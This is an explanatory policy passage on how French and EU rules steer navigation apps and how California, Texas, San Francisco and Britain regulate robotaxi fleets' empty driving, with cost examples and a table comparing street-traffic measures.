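The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 2.2.2022* (2022) requires navigation services to "process and include" the traffic rules, restrictions, circulation plans and temporary traffic measures that authorities publish in digital form, at no extra cost to users. A circulation plan is a permanent set of measures to guide traffic where disturbances keep recurring.

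To steer the apps under this regulation, a town must draw up a plan and publish it in machine-readable form at the country's official access point for transport data. The regulation does not require towns to draw up a plan, or to digitise one that exists only on paper. Since 1 January 2025, authorities have had to make important data such as closures and restrictions available for all public roads, if they already hold the data digitally. For other types of data, the deadline on ordinary roads is 1 January 2028.

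The regulation also doesn't define what including a plan means when an app ranks its routes. If a plan bans through traffic on a street, an app that still recommends that street is clearly ignoring the plan. But if the plan only states a preference for the main road, an app might show that preference and still rank the side street first. The preamble states that services should reflect road authorities' priorities, but a preamble alone does not create a duty.

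France later went further than the regulation in dealing with traffic rules kept on paper. A draft from the Ministère de l'aménagement du territoire et de la décentralisation, *Décret relatif à la numérisation des données et informations de circulation*, requires authorities to record their traffic rules digitally, whatever form the rules are in now. The government issued a decree on this in March 2026. This would fill a gap in towns' digital records, but small towns will have to do the digitising.

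Enforcement has been slower. The agency officially responsible for checking compliance had not existed since July 2019, according to *Avis n° 2025-080 du 13 novembre 2025* (2025), an opinion by France's transport regulator, the Autorité de régulation des transports. A law of April 2025 gave the task to the regulator. During the debate on that law, left-wing members of parliament proposed letting the regulator punish breaches, arguing that the power to find them would otherwise be of little use (Cernon, Abomangoli and colleagues, *Amendement n° 123*, 2024). Parliament rejected the proposal.

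The rules for the checks were not yet final in 2026. Under the French Ministry of Spatial Planning and Decentralisation's draft *Decree on the arrangements for implementing Article L.1513-3 of the Transport Code*, navigation services would have to send the regulator a declaration of compliance by 15 January each year and hand over data on request. France notified the European Commission of the draft on 8 April 2026, according to the Direction générale des entreprises' *Draft decree implementing Article L.1513-3 of the Transport Code* (2026). In June the regulator began surveying the companies and road authorities affected. The Autorité de régulation des transports' *Consultation publique relative à la mise en œuvre de la réglementation* (2026) states that the survey was meant to learn about the sector, not to check compliance, and that the decree on the regulator's checks was still to come.

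There is no sign that France has yet penalised an app under either set of rules. The regulator's new task covers the traffic-data rules but not the 2022 duty on secondary roads, which is in a different part of the transport code. Nobody has measured whether the 2022 duty moved any traffic, so it is too early to call this kind of rule ineffective.

### Permits, reports and charges for robotaxi fleets

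A regulator can influence a robotaxi fleet more directly than it can influence an app, since the fleet's company controls every car and needs permission to operate. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles decides where and under what conditions driverless cars may run, and the Public Utilities Commission licenses the passenger service and collects the mileage reports.

The order that kept Waymo off California's freeways in November 2026 shows how quickly a permit condition can work, because an operator can reroute all its cars at once. But long trips then move to city streets, just as a parking ban can increase empty driving. Regulators therefore need to ask where the cars will go before restricting a fleet.

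Mileage reports have no such side effect, but they don't restrict anything. People outside Waymo know how far its cars drive empty only because of these reports. Yet empty miles per trip have hardly changed since late 2023, so publishing the figures has not visibly reduced them. The figures are also statewide, so residents can't use them to find out how many empty cars passed a particular house.

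California also lets emergency officials tell operators to keep their cars out of an area. Under Assembly Bill 1777, passed in 2024, officials have been able since July 2026 to send an operator an electronic message marking out the area. The operator then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it. This could prevent blockages that stop fire engines, but it does not help a street where empty cars wait every night. In Westchester, Los Angeles, the council member relied on Waymo's agreement to stop parking there.

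San Francisco taxes ride-hailing fares, including those for driverless cars, at 3.25 percent when a passenger rides alone and 1.5 percent when passengers share. The tax on a $20 fare for one rider is 65 cents, whether the car drove one empty mile beforehand or ten. It may discourage some rides, but it gives the operator no reason to cut empty travel.

A charge of 30 cents for every empty mile would give an operator a financial reason to drive fewer of them. With 2.8 empty miles per trip, as in California in June 2026, the operator would pay 84 cents a trip. If it cut its empty miles by a quarter, it would save 21 cents a trip.

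However, a mileage charge does least to discourage circling in the worst traffic. In the earlier example, a car costs 15 cents a mile to run and metered parking costs $4 an hour. With the added charge, circling at 20 miles an hour costs $9 an hour, so parking is cheaper. At 2 miles an hour, circling costs only 90 cents an hour, so the operator would still save money by staying on the road. A charge of 7 cents for each minute that an empty car spends driving would come to $4.20 an hour at any speed and make parking cheaper in both cases.

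Texas cities have much less control because a 2017 state law bars them from regulating automated vehicles. Austin cannot limit the size of a fleet, order it off a street or charge it for empty miles. The state's public register of automated vehicles doesn't record the miles they drive. Austin can still use turn bans, speed humps and traffic filters that apply to all cars.

The argument for state control resembles the one against Leonia. A robotaxi may cross several towns on one trip, and a company would struggle to follow different rules in each. A town that banned the cars would also push them onto its neighbours' roads. Residents argue that the nuisance is local, while the officials who can stop it may be hundreds of miles away. California's cities don't control permits either, so San Francisco's mayor had to turn to the state after the July 4th jam.

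In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows the national government to issue permits for driverless passenger services. A service that resembles a taxi or minicab first needs the consent of the local authority that licenses those vehicles, which in London is Transport for London. A city that can refuse consent is in a strong position to negotiate about waiting places or mileage reports. But this power applies to the service as a whole, and refusing would also deprive people of rides they want. There is no measured effect on traffic yet.

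### When several companies use the same street

Limits on individual companies protect residents less as more companies arrive. If a city allows each operator to send 20 empty cars an hour down a residential street, four operators can send 80 without breaking the rule. The agreement in Westchester has the same flaw because it binds only Waymo.

The measures differ in whether they can reduce each kind of traffic, and in how they hold up as the number of companies grows.

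| Measure | Cut-through traffic | Empty robotaxis | With several companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident-only closure | Falls, if the law allows the closure | Falls, if the closure covers them | Works, but every map must show it |
| Timed turn ban | Falls at the banned hours, may move next door | Falls at the banned hours | Works, but every map must show it |
| Speed humps | Falls somewhat | Hardly changes | Works |
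| Traffic filter | Falls a lot | Through trips stop, but cars may turn round | Works |
| France's duty on apps | Unknown | Not designed for them | Each app can blame the others |
| Agreement with one operator | No effect | That operator's cars leave | Needs a new agreement with each |
| Charge on empty travel | No effect | Falls, if the charge is high enough | Works |

A charge on empty travel still works with several companies because each pays for its own cars. It would also give them a reason to share bookings, which would shorten the drive to each pickup. Basing part of operators' pay on everyone's travel time, as in the simulations of rival fleets, also works with several companies, but it doesn't account for the effects on people who live along the roads.

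To enforce a limit on the total traffic in a street, an authority would need data from every company that uses the street. European road authorities may ask navigation services for traffic data on fair commercial terms, but the European Commission's regulation does not entitle them to receive it. French rules go further and make certain traffic data from navigation services and carmakers accessible to road managers, according to the Autorité de régulation des transports. These data describe the state of the traffic, but to find out which company had sent the cars, an authority would need each company's record of the routes it recommended or drove.
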